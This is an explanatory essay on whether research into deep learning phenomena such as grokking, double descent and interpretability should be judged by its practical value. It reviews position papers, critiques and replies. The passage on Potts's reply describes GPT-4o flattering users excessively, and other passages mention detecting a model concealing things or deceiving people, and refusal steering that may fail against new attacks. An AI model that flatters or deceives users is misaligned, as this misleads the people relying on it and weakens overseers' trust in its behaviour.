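# Should research on deep learning phenomena be judged by its practical value?

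## The question, and the terms needed to discuss it

Deep learning is the method behind most current AI systems. Engineers take a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and tune those numbers on data until the network does a task well. They can usually do this without knowing why the result works. A separate body of research tries to find out why. Some researchers study odd regularities in how networks train, some build mathematical theories of training, and some examine the inner workings of trained networks. They disagree about whether to judge an explanation mainly by what it later lets people do or by how well it explains.

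In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right but still failed on most of the others. Its accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network does the addition (it treats each number as an angle and rotates around a circle) and found that this mechanism had been growing steadily while accuracy on the unseen sums was still low. The explanation is satisfying, but engineers don't encounter this delayed jump when they build products. In *Not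 All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) describe grokking as no practical concern in training frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

The other paper, Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), has the opposite profile. Shazeer replaced one type of layer in the Transformer, the design behind most language models, with gated layers. These multiply two transformed copies of their input together. Shazeer shrank the new layers so that every model had the same number of adjustable numbers and needed the same amount of computation. A variant named SwiGLU lowered the prediction error on held-out text from 1.677 to 1.636 and raised the average score on a set of language tests from 72.76 to 74.56. Shazeer offered "no explanation" for the improvements and credited "divine benevolence". SwiGLU is now widely used.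 *Prox* (2026), a paper on language-model efficiency, lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it.

By what standard should a reviewer, a funder or a student in search of a project prefer one of these papers to the other?

### Networks, training and error

A network's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. An input, such as a sentence turned into numbers, passes through a series of layers. Each layer uses its parameters to combine the numbers it receives, then passes the result on. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change with the input even though the parameters normally stay fixed once training ends.

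Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into training: an architecture (the layout of the layers), a dataset, a task that assigns the network a score, and a learning rule. The score is usually a loss L, a number that is lower when the network does better. In its simplest form the learning rule is

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the parameters and ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the parameters a little the other way. The step size η is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose and the training itself does not learn.

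Training error is the error on the examples used for these steps. Test error, the one that matters to a user, is the error on examples held back from training. A network that memorises its training examples without learning the pattern behind them has low training error and high test error. Researchers call this overfitting. In ordinary large-scale training the two errors fall more or less together, which is why grokking looked so strange. Double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets bigger, was similarly unexpected.

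Test error is, by definition, training error plus the gap between the two, so a change to a network can help by lowering training error or by narrowing the gap. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, used this distinction to study why gated layers work better, a question Shazeer had left open six years earlier. They analysed simplified two-layer networks in a mathematical regime where the speed of training depends on a single quantity, the condition number κ. After t steps the loss is at most (1 − 1/κ)^t times its starting value, so a smaller κ means faster training. With n training examples of d numbers each, κ grows like n/d for an ordinary layer and like n/d² for a gated one. In experiments on larger networks, including GPT-2, they found that gating left the gap about the same, so gated layers seem to do better because they fit the training data faster.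 This explanation is partial, since the proof assumes random inputs and two layers, and it came well after engineers had adopted gated layers.

### What the research tries to do

Research on deep learning phenomena starts from a surprising behaviour and tries to find out when it occurs and what causes it. Jeffares and van der Schaar take their definition of a phenomenon from a 2019 workshop, which asked for "interesting and unusual behavior observed in deep nets" that researchers can isolate and analyse. They narrow it to what they call edge cases, which are phenomena that challenge expectations but rarely appear when people train networks for real use. Grokking is one of their examples.

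Deep learning theorists look for mathematics that predicts how training will go. Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every parameter and every update, but there are so many of them, interacting in such complicated ways, that training is still hard to predict. They therefore want a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that describes training by aggregate quantities, much as physicists describe a gas by its pressure rather than by the path of each molecule.

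Interpretability research studies how a trained model produces its behaviour. In mechanistic interpretability, the more demanding version, researchers look for the internal computations responsible. The circle in the grokking paper is a finding of this type, and Nanda and colleagues tested it by removing frequencies from the network. Accuracy dropped to chance when they removed the handful they thought the network used, and performance improved slightly when they removed the other 95% instead. Such a clean result is easier to get in a tiny network than in a language model, where researchers have relied on tools such as sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.

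These lines of work overlap. The grokking paper applies interpretability to a phenomenon, and Lyu and colleagues apply theory to a piece of engineering.

### What "practical value" can mean

Practical value often means better models, which are more accurate or cost less to train and run. SwiGLU is a clear example. Simon and colleagues have this meaning in mind when they hope that theory will speed up training and reduce trial-and-error tuning of hyperparameters.

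It can also mean safer models, ones whose behaviour people can check, predict and correct. Simon and colleagues treat safety as a separate reason for theory, arguing that a government will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. Either kind of progress can happen without the other. A new layer that helps a model predict text more accurately doesn't help an auditor find out whether the model is concealing something, and a method that detects concealment may not change the model's test scores.

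Results can also have practical value indirectly, when other researchers build on them. Nanda and colleagues used their account of the adding network to derive two measures that improve smoothly before the jump in test accuracy. They hoped that measures like these would help people anticipate sudden changes in larger models. If someone develops that idea into a working monitor, the paper will have had indirect practical value. But this kind of value is easy to overcount, because papers on a puzzle can keep leading to more papers on the same puzzle. The useful notion is downstream value, which is the use that people outside a line of research make of its results in engineering, safety or other research. A grokking paper has no downstream value so far if it has been cited only in other grokking papers.

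So two people can agree that research should be useful and still disagree about most cases. Someone who counts only better models as useful will probably dismiss the adding network, while someone who also counts tools for other researchers may not.

### Who is judging, and when

A student choosing a project has to guess how the work will turn out and who might want it, and also consider what they can do with the resources they have. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the phenomenon, noted that anyone can quickly reproduce such experiments on a single graphics processor. That matters a lot to a student who has only one and no access to a company's cluster, whatever the odds that the work will have a practical use.

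A reviewer can check whether a finished paper's evidence supports its claims, but most of the paper's usefulness, if it ever has any, comes later. Even Shazeer's paper became important only once it was adopted. A reviewer in 2020 would have seen a modest gain on a model of ordinary size, along with test scores that Shazeer called noisy.

Funders judge many projects together, so they can expect a programme as a whole to produce something useful while accepting that most of its projects won't. A student with one thesis to write can't spread the risk in the same way.

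Someone assessing a field in hindsight can look at outcomes, but the verdict still depends on the date. Someone assessing research on gated layers in 2025 would have found a widely used design with no settled explanation of why it worked. A year later, there was at least a partial explanation. Hindsight also doesn't show what the same people would have produced had they worked on something else, which is the most important comparison.

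A standard can therefore suit one of these acts and not another. We can reasonably ask how useful a field has been after ten years, but a reviewer's answer to the same question about a paper submitted last week would depend mostly on how well the reviewer can forecast.

### Understanding and use

The argument is older than deep learning. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the United States' wartime research effort, set out a plan for peacetime science in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (reissued by the US National Science Foundation; NSF, 2023). "Basic research is performed without thought of practical ends," Bush wrote. He held that it yields general knowledge, which applied research then turns into complete answers to particular problems. He was certain that some basic research would prove highly useful, but thought nobody could accurately predict which projects would.

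The political scientist Donald Stokes objected to the separation. His model case in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) was Louis Pasteur, who wanted to understand disease and fermentation at the most fundamental level, and also to stop wine from spoiling and protect cattle from anthrax. On a line running from basic to applied research, Pasteur would belong at both ends. Stokes's essay *Completing the Bush Model* replaces the line with two questions: does the work seek fundamental understanding, and do considerations of use guide it? The answers give four combinations. Stokes named three of them after people, and each has an example in deep learning.

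| | Use does not guide the work | Use guides the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Bohr: solving deep linear networks | Pasteur: carrying hyperparameters from small networks to large ones |
| **Does not seek it** | Unnamed: a catalogue of where a phenomenon appears | Edison: SwiGLU |

Deep linear networks leave out the nonlinear step between layers, so they can represent only straight-line relationships, however many layers they have. They aren't useful as products, but theorists study them because their training equations can be solved. Simon and colleagues compare such solvable cases to the harmonic oscillator in physics. Researchers working on hyperparameter transfer study how settings like the step size should change as a network gets wider. This is a basic question about training, and answering it also lets engineers tune a small network, which takes less compute,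 and reuse the settings on a large one.

Stokes insisted that the unnamed cell was "not empty". Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur’s Quadrant*, quotes his example, the patient recording of markings and sightings that went into a field guide to North American birds. A survey of which datasets and architectures produce grokking, made only for the record, would belong there too. Jeffares and van der Schaar also call for catalogues of phenomena, but as raw material for better theories, which puts their catalogues one row up, with research that seeks understanding.

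Papers don't always fit into one cell. Nanda and colleagues studied a toy problem, but they opened with the worry that larger models may suddenly acquire harmful behaviour, so their paper falls somewhere between Bohr's cell and Pasteur's. Stokes allowed for this and saw no need for a strict yes or no answer to either question.

The grid sorts research by its motives. It doesn't rank the cells or predict how a project will turn out. Niels Bohr had no immediate use in mind when he worked on the structure of the atom, but his results changed the world. Stokes drew no arrows on the grid, and Klahr complains that later writers have added some pointing to Pasteur's corner, as if all research ought to end up there. The grid does rule out the assumption that a researcher who cares about use must care less about understanding.

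### Who takes part

Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar, machine learning researchers at Cambridge, wrote their position paper for ICML, one of the field's main conferences. Simon, Kunin and their twelve co-authors are theorists, most of them at American universities and research institutes. Companies play a larger part in interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from smaller organisations such as Apollo Research and EleutherAI, and from universities. One of them, Eric Michaud, also co-wrote the theorists' paper. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team set out its position in the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda, who led the work on the adding network, presented that position in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).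 Reviewers and funders mostly take part through the papers they accept and the programmes they fund, rather than by publishing a position.

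## The argument that explanations should be ranked by their usefulness

Jeffares and van der Schaar don't want researchers to give up on grokking or double descent. They object to the usual way of explaining these phenomena, one at a time, with a hypothesis made for the occasion. Their case for ranking explanations by usefulness runs roughly as follows:

1. Many well-known deep learning phenomena are edge cases, which engineers rarely meet when they train networks for real use.
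2. When a phenomenon causes trouble in practice, or offers a benefit that people could exploit, there is a reason to resolve it, and a narrow explanation may be enough for that.
3. An edge case does neither, so a narrow explanation of it may be worth no more than the solution to a puzzle.
4. An edge case can still reveal that a general belief about deep learning is wrong, and general beliefs do affect practice.
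5. Researchers should therefore use edge cases to refine broad theories, and should choose which theories to work on by their expected usefulness.

### How rare the phenomena are, and how much people study them

The paper's main example besides grokking and double descent is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019. They hypothesised that any large, randomly initialised network contains a smaller one that would reach the same accuracy if trained alone from the same starting values.

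By 5 June 2025 the papers that introduced these three ideas had 7,272 citations between them. Jeffares and van der Schaar also searched the papers accepted at the main machine learning conferences of 2024 for the phrases "double descent", "grokking" and "lottery ticket", and found at least one of them in 149 papers at NeurIPS, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR. A single mention was enough, so the counts include papers that only cite double descent in passing. The phenomena are clearly well known in the field, but a complaint about misdirected effort depends on how many people spend their time explaining them, which is harder to determine.

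The claim that these phenomena are edge cases is easy to accept for grokking, which researchers mostly produce on small arithmetic datasets. Whether double descent is an edge case depends on the training recipe, because ordinary regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from fitting noise) tends to remove it. Lottery tickets fit the definition badly, since Jeffares and van der Schaar accept strong evidence that they exist in a broad range of networks. But the original way of finding one starts by training the full network, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed, and later attempts to find them in advance have made little progress. Lottery tickets may therefore be common but impossible to exploit with current methods. An explanation that let researchers exploit them would have practical value even if it applied to nothing else.

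### Narrow hypotheses and broad theories

The central distinction, which comes from Karl Popper, is between narrow ad hoc hypotheses and broad explanatory theories. Popper criticised scientists for rescuing a theory from an awkward observation by adding an assumption with no other testable consequences. Jeffares and van der Schaar define a narrow ad hoc hypothesis in deep learning as an explanation fitted after the fact to one phenomenon, with no implications beyond it, and a broad explanatory theory as an account of some general aspect of deep learning that a phenomenon can test, correct or refute. They admit that where a given explanation falls between the two is partly a matter of judgement.

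Their model of good practice is the effect of double descent on the bias-variance tradeoff, a standard idea in statistics. Suppose a model f̂ learns from a random sample of data. Its expected squared error at an input x is

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var[f̂(x)] + σ²

where f is the true relationship, y is the observed answer and σ² is noise that no model can predict. The difference E[f̂(x)] − f(x) is the bias, which is large when the model is too simple to follow the true relationship. The variance is how much the prediction would change with a different training sample. On the conventional view, bias falls and variance rises as models get more flexible, so test error traces a U and the best model is somewhere in the middle.

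The equation follows from algebra, so no experiment can refute it. Double descent counts against the expectation people attached to the equation, that a bigger model can only do worse beyond the bottom of the U. This matters to an engineer deciding whether to pay for a bigger model after a moderately big one has started to overfit. Regularisation tends to flatten the double-descent curve, so the engineer may never see it, but can still use the general lesson that more parameters needn't mean more overfitting.

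### The prime-number theory

Jeffares and van der Schaar invented a bad theory and supplied evidence for it to illustrate the kind of explanation they oppose. They ran a double descent experiment and a grokking experiment from the recent literature, averaging over ten random seeds. They then rounded every parameter to a whole number and counted the primes. In both experiments the count tracked test performance, though it was computed without the test labels. One might then propose that training favours prime-valued parameters because of hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data. An engineer who believed this could try to control the number of primes in a network, but doing so would not help.

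The match occurs because parameters grow. In the grokking network, most of them start very close to zero and so round to zero. Neither zero nor one is prime, so a parameter has to reach about 1.5 before it rounds to the smallest prime, 2. Parameters get that large only later in training, when test accuracy is also rising. In the double descent experiment, the total also depends on the number of parameters.

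Rejecting the prime theory doesn't seem to require a standard of usefulness. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the parameters feeding into such a unit by ten, and dividing those leading out of it by ten, leaves the network's output the same for every input. This changes the count of primes but can't change test accuracy, so a scientist with no interest in applications would also drop the theory. Jeffares and van der Schaar come close to saying so when they write that theories of this kind "must have predictive power more broadly". That requirement tests whether an explanation holds in new cases, and Popper's complaint about special assumptions was also about testability.

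Ranking by usefulness matters more once the explanation no longer involves primes and relies only on the size of the parameters. Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest that even this explanation may offer little broader insight, and so may not count as useful either. But they also cite experiments in which researchers produced grokking on other types of data by starting with greatly enlarged parameters, so parameter size does predict something outside the original setting. That may interest someone who wants to understand training, but someone who only wants to train better models has less reason to care, because nobody sets up real networks that way.

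Jeffares and van der Schaar's other example is a record of every parameter, activation and gradient (the direction and size of each update during training), which one can write down for any network. This record is harder to dismiss as a failed prediction, because it accounts for everything the network does. They call it a perfect explanation in the most narrow sense, but find it unsatisfying because it teaches no general principles that anyone could use to make practical advances.

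You can't use the record for one network to predict how a second will behave without running the second as well. This lack of general principles would be enough to make the record fail as an explanation. So both of the paper's examples of worthless explanation fail by the standards of people who care only about understanding, and neither can settle the dispute with them.

The two standards do give different results in other cases. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that narrow explanations can be valuable when the phenomenon is common in practice. Deep ensembles, in which engineers train several networks and combine their predictions, work well so consistently that even a narrow account of why might be useful. The standards differ in the opposite direction on the theory of deep linear networks. Someone who thinks this theory is worth having whether or not it ever helps an engineer disagrees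 with Jeffares and van der Schaar, while someone who just finds the prime theory silly can still agree with them.

In their account, researchers use evidence to decide whether a theory is right, and expected usefulness only to decide which theories to pursue and which parts of them to test. This is closer to ranking questions than ranking answers, and it is easier to defend because it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe a convenient explanation over a true one.

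### From what researchers value to what they should value

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that expected usefulness should decide which questions to pursue. They base this on sociotechnical pragmatism, which they summarise as the principle that the value of research is rooted in its downstream impact, whether technical or social. They take the principle from *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, where Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) use it for a different purpose, to discuss how to judge and govern AI systems. Watson and colleagues contrast pragmatism with "dogmatism", the belief that better technology will solve social problems, and "skepticism", the habit of putting the harms of technology first. One of their examples is a Dutch system that wrongly accused thousands of families of welfare fraud. They say a pragmatist would judge such a system by what it does in its setting, compared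 with the available alternatives, and by the goals of the people it affects.

In a short passage on the philosophical tradition of Peirce, James and Dewey, Watson and colleagues make the claim that Jeffares and van der Schaar need: "A theory with no practical implications is little more than a formal exercise." They state this as a principle of the tradition and explain what it means for AI policy. They don't defend it against a mathematician or a physicist who thinks some formal exercises are worth doing.

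Jeffares and van der Schaar say they aren't judging the purpose of science, only observing that pragmatism fits the intuitions and incentives of most people in deep learning. They cite a survey of the values that machine learning papers state. Yet their conclusions are about what researchers should do, and the fact that most researchers share an aim doesn't show that they should keep it.

The argument works better as conditional advice. Researchers who want their work to be useful, and who are studying a phenomenon that almost never occurs in practice, should look for what it implies about things that do occur. This advice is sound and probably applies to most people in the field. But it doesn't give researchers who only want to understand the phenomenon a reason to want something else. The field as a whole aims to be useful, but it doesn't follow that every project should.

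Pragmatism itself also makes it hard to produce a single ranking of explanations for the whole field. Watson and colleagues discuss AI systems that people judge on two scales at once, such as accuracy and fairness. One system dominates another if it is better on at least one scale and no worse on the other. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto frontier, and Watson and colleagues hold that nobody can pick the best point on it without knowing the context. Suppose we score explanations for breadth and usefulness in the same way. Almost any other explanation would dominate the prime theory. But a general theory of simplified networks and a narrow fix for a common training failure may both be on the frontier, and a consistent pragmatist would then have to ask who is choosing between them and for what purpose.

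Jeffares and van der Schaar also deliberately leave the definition of "useful" open, and they include benefits that arrive only in the very long term. They suggest that the biggest effect of double descent may be that researchers have rethought basic ideas, such as the role of memorisation in learning. Most defenders of curiosity-driven research would count that as useful too. The broader the definition, the fewer people would disagree with ranking explanations by usefulness, and the less the ranking helps a student choose between two projects.

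### What the by-products show

Jeffares and van der Schaar observe that much of the practical value of this research came as a by-product of studying phenomena rather than from resolving them. For instance, a group studying grokking noticed a numerical instability in a standard function called softmax and designed a more stable version. Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that researchers should look for such value more deliberately.

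The record counts against the idea that the way to get value from grokking is to finish explaining it, since the benefits came while people were pursuing something else. But it is weak evidence about whether planning would have done better than luck. A stricter demand for usefulness at the start might have ruled out the projects that produced them. However, hindsight can't show how a more planned effort would have done, and a list of successes leaves out the projects that produced nothing.

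Researchers can also plan their work without predicting its applications. They can pick a phenomenon because it conflicts with a belief that many people rely on, and design experiments to find out which part of the belief is wrong. This seems to be the most persuasive version of what Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend, and someone motivated purely by curiosity could do it too.

### The recommendations, and two replies

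Jeffares and van der Schaar make three groups of recommendations. They want researchers to describe phenomena more completely before explaining them, and to share code so that each new paper doesn't have to recreate the effect. They want the possible use of a result to guide a project from the start, when it is usually an afterthought. And they want stricter scientific habits, including preregistration (publishing the plan of an experiment before running it), negative results, and direct comparison of rival explanations. A checklist turns these into questions. Sorted by what they are about, some of the main ones are:

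| Stage | About the explanation | About its use |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | In which settings does the phenomenon occur? Which theories does it challenge? | Does it occur in real applications? What is the best result that progress could bring? |
| Doing the work | What does the explanation predict beyond this setup? Could the choice of metric produce the effect? | Is practical use influencing which questions to pursue? |
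| Writing up | Can others reproduce the findings? Where do they conflict with earlier work? | How are the findings useful? If they aren't yet, when might they be? |

Someone who rejected pragmatism could accept the whole middle column. That column would also address most of the problems with the prime theory, since a researcher who had to say what the theory predicts elsewhere would soon have difficulty. Pragmatism matters in the right-hand column, where the answers are mostly forecasts.

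Jeffares and van der Schaar consider the objection that some research is pure curiosity and needs no practical purpose. They reply that this is common in parts of pure mathematics and philosophy, but that most people in deep learning want their work to be useful eventually. They don't want to stop anyone from following personal interests and ask only that people think more about possible impact. This request is much milder than their talk of unequal value would suggest, and it leaves open whether reviewers comparing papers should give less weight to one with no foreseeable use.

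Another objection is that none of this is new, because many researchers already study phenomena for their wider implications. Jeffares and van der Schaar agree that some do. They reply that typical papers don't follow the practices they recommend, which suggests that the idea hasn't reached most research, though they concede that this judgement is subjective. It would be possible to check. Someone could take a random sample of papers on grokking and score them against the checklist. (To the objection that nobody can foresee which theories will be useful, they answer that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one.)

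### The same complaint about interpretability

Critics of interpretability had been making a similar argument for two years. Stephen Casper began a twelve-part series with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023). Casper's main complaint was that engineers working on real safety problems hardly used the tools that interpretability researchers made. Casper also thought too many papers presented hand-picked examples from tiny networks trained on artificial tasks, and even there, finding the mechanism took experts a lot of work. Nobody needs deep learning for a task that a person can write a short program to do, so success on such tasks may not carry over to the models that matter.

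Casper proposed judging an interpretability tool like any other tool, by comparing it with the simplest method that does the same job. A good explanation should let people predict how a model will handle new inputs, control the model by editing it, or replace it with something simpler. Prediction is an ordinary test of whether the explanation is correct, while controlling or replacing the model is an engineering achievement.

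Casper counted the study of the network that adds numbers modulo 113 among the most thorough in the field, and thought it left little room for doubt about how the network works. He also listed it among papers that had shown little engineering value. He accepted the explanation as correct and objected only to its lack of usefulness. Casper didn't want exploratory work like this to stop, but he didn't think it should take up most of the field's effort.

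Segerie (2023) went further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a response to Neel Nanda's list of twenty ways interpretability might make AI safer. Segerie's general objection was that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it. Segerie thought that if a company announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would most likely have found out by prompting the model. Segerie also argued that interpretability comes after the discovery. People first saw grokking in accuracy curves and only later looked inside the network. Likewise, researchers found through ordinary measurements that language models suddenly learn to copy repeated sequences, then used interpretability to link this to components called induction heads.

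This is a fair point about discovery, but most explanations in science come after the observation, and their value depends on what they let people work out next. Segerie had a better argument against one plan, which was to list all the features in a model (roughly, the concepts it represents) and check for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous model or to one that merely recognises dangerous objects, so even a complete and accurate list might not show whether the model is safe. Segerie also worried that successful interpretability would help companies build more powerful models, in which case its usefulness to engineers could count against it.

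In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published by AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) describe the returns from more than a decade of interpretability work as "roughly nonexistent". Part of their argument is about size. The parameters of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they reason, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation must therefore leave out the exceptions, and risks often arise in unusual situations.

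The complete record of a model's parameters and gradients is accurate but too long to help anyone, while a summary is short enough to use but misses cases that matter. This dilemma applies mainly to explanations of a whole model. Someone who wants to know why a model fails at one task doesn't need a summary of everything else it can do.

Hendrycks and Hiscott cite several different types of past failure. Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of an image a model relied on, but in a 2020 study they barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. In 2021 another group found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to a different dataset. These explanations were wrong, or at least much less general than they had seemed, so they would have disappointed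 a pure scientist as much as an engineer. The sparse autoencoder is a better example for the usefulness argument because it was tested on a task people want done. It did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability and more on representation engineering, in which researchers read and change patterns of activity spread across many neurons without tracing individual circuits. They say they have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. Their article is therefore partly an argument for the research programme they work on over another one.

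### Potts's reply

The most systematic reply is *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), which Christopher Potts wrote for a meeting of interpretability researchers organised by the companies Goodfire and Anthropic. He answers the objection that large networks are too complex to understand by arguing that they should be easier to understand than biological systems, because people designed and built them and can inspect them completely, and that biologists haven't given up.

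Potts gives several examples to answer the claim that interpretability has produced no improvements. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus built a better image classifier by using a new method for examining such models. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, a family of alternatives to the Transformer. Researchers also found that vision models were using some parts of an image as scratch space, and improved the models by giving them dedicated "register" tokens.

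Segerie treats induction heads as an example of interpretability adding little to what simple measurements had already shown, while Potts treats them as a success. Both can be right, because Segerie was asking whether the finding makes AI safer or helps to predict future systems, and Potts is counting improvements to models. Much of the argument about whether interpretability "works" is likewise between people who are judging it by different standards.

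Potts also claims more broadly that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and that this analysis is interpretability even when it is informal. This is less convincing, because if every careful look at a network counts, then interpretability gets credit for nearly all progress in AI, and nobody could show that it had failed. The critics were asking about a specific set of techniques, so the specific list is a better answer to them.

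Potts concedes most of the point on safety, where he says he still has no success story. He gives the example of OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which began to flatter users excessively. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no account of the model's internal mechanism played a part. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on extensive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such testing is no longer enough.

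Like the critics, he wants researchers to study phenomena that people care about and to produce more concrete improvements. But he also wants deeper theory, and he likes that researchers often put the thrill of discovery ahead of practical applications. He reminds discouraged colleagues that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption. That example shows that people can be wrong to dismiss a field, but not how often they are, since nobody keeps a list of obscure fields that stayed obscure.

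### What has changed since 2023

When Casper and Segerie wrote, the people they criticised mostly hoped for a full account of how models work. Even a sceptic who called the current work far from useful, in a December 2023 debate titled *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, said it was hard to be confident that a new field would fail. The complaint about tiny networks has since become somewhat weaker. Google DeepMind researchers analysed one ability of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, although Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that this took months and that the explanation held up less well after a small change in the task's format.

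More significantly, some of the field's leaders came to agree with part of the criticism. Nanda, whose list Segerie had attacked, told Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that he had gone from hoping to reverse-engineer models completely to seeing interpretability as one useful tool among many. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues also take seriously the concern that much of the work has had no practical impact. They blame the way researchers evaluate results more than a lack of new methods.

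There is also better evidence, and it only partly favours the critics. When Nanda's team tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, the autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind, as Segerie would have predicted. But they did well at suggesting explanations for behaviour nobody had explained. It is harder to name a simple alternative for that task, because the researcher doesn't yet know what to test for. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* recommends looking for problems of roughly this type, which people can't define by a model's inputs and outputs alone.

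One of the simpler methods that won was steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In 2023 Segerie wasn't sure that steering should count as interpretability. Researchers who use it work with the model's internals, but they don't need to know how the model computes its answer. Whether the recent results look like a defeat or a success for interpretability therefore depends partly on whether steering is counted as interpretability.

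The newest criticism of usefulness as a standard comes from Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), who warn in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a method can work on the cases researchers tried and fail elsewhere. Suppose that researchers change some activations and a model begins to refuse harmful requests. They have shown that the change works on the prompts they tested, but not that they found the mechanism behind refusal or that the change will still work against new ways to trick the model. Several explanations may fit the same result but lead to different predictions about the next attack, so a developer who wants to rely on the method has a practical reason to find out which one is true.

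## What double descent and grokking gave to practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar base much of their case on the history of particular phenomena, and the history of double descent and grokking is detailed enough to check. They are right that practitioners rarely encounter either effect, but it is less clear how much the two phenomena contributed to the benefits their paper lists.

### Double descent in the original experiments

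Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained models of increasing size on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their simplest models computed N fixed random features of each image and adjusted only the weights that combined them. As N grew from small values, test error at first followed the U-shaped curve that textbooks predict. At N = 10,000, the model had just enough weights to fit every training image exactly, but it could not classify new digits. Past this point, which researchers call the interpolation threshold, test error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U.

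A similar curve appeared in ordinary two-layer networks trained on 4,000 digits. Each digit has ten outputs to fit, so the threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. Random forests, which average many decision trees, produced the same shape, so the effect isn't specific to neural networks.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues tested larger networks. They trained versions of ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, of different sizes on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, after giving 15% of the training images a wrong label. Test error again peaked at the size where the network could barely fit its training set. Test error also fell, rose and fell again as they trained a single large network for longer. Some translation models did worse when trained on 4.5 times as many sentences, because fitting more data takes a larger model,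 so the peak had moved to the size they were using.

To describe all of this at once, they defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure T as

EMC(T) = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }

"Deep Double Descent" defines a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with an average training error of at most ε. The researchers expect that when this number is close to the number of examples actually used, a larger model or longer training may increase test error. The definition is loose, since they had no principled way to choose ε and set it to 0.1.

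### Why the error peaks

Linear regression shows the same peak, and there the mathematics is exact. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, considered n training examples with p features each, all independent and normally distributed. The quantity to predict is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance s. When p is smaller than n, the model uses ordinary least squares. When p is larger, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the model takes the one whose squares have the smallest sum. The noise in the training data then adds this much to the expected test error:

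s·p/(n − p − 1) when p ≤ n − 2

s·n/(p − n − 1) when p ≥ n + 2

The expected error is infinite for the three values of p in between. Any relevant feature the model leaves out acts like extra noise and increases s.

There is also a bias term. It is zero while p is at most n, and B(1 − n/p) after that, where B is the sum of the squares of the true weights. With more features than examples, the data determine the weights in only n of the p possible directions. The smallest solution puts zero in all the others and so loses part of the signal. For n = 100:

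| Features p | Error from noise | Error from bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02s | 0 |
| 90 | 10s | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1s | 0.09B |
| 1,000 | 0.11s | 0.90B |

With 90 features and 100 examples, some combinations of features hardly vary in the training data. Estimating their weights in effect means dividing by a number close to zero, which magnifies the noise. With 1,000 features, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the set with the smallest weights overall spreads the noise thinly across them.

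The noise column on its own makes the second descent look better than it is. If the added features carry no information, the model with 1,000 features beats the one with 50 only when s is about as large as B. Bigger models win when each extra feature carries a little of the signal. Belkin, Hsu and Xu plot a case with 40 examples, a signal of total size 1 spread over 100 features, and noise of variance 1/25. If features enter the model in random order, their formula gives a total expected error of 1.04 with no features, 1.72 with 20, 25.7 with 38 and 0.67 with all 100, so the best choice is to use them all. But if someone could add the most useful features first, the best model would have fewer features than examples, as the textbooks recommend. People who train neural networks don't usually know in advance which features will matter, so the random-order case is probably closer to their situation.

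### How regularisation removes the peak

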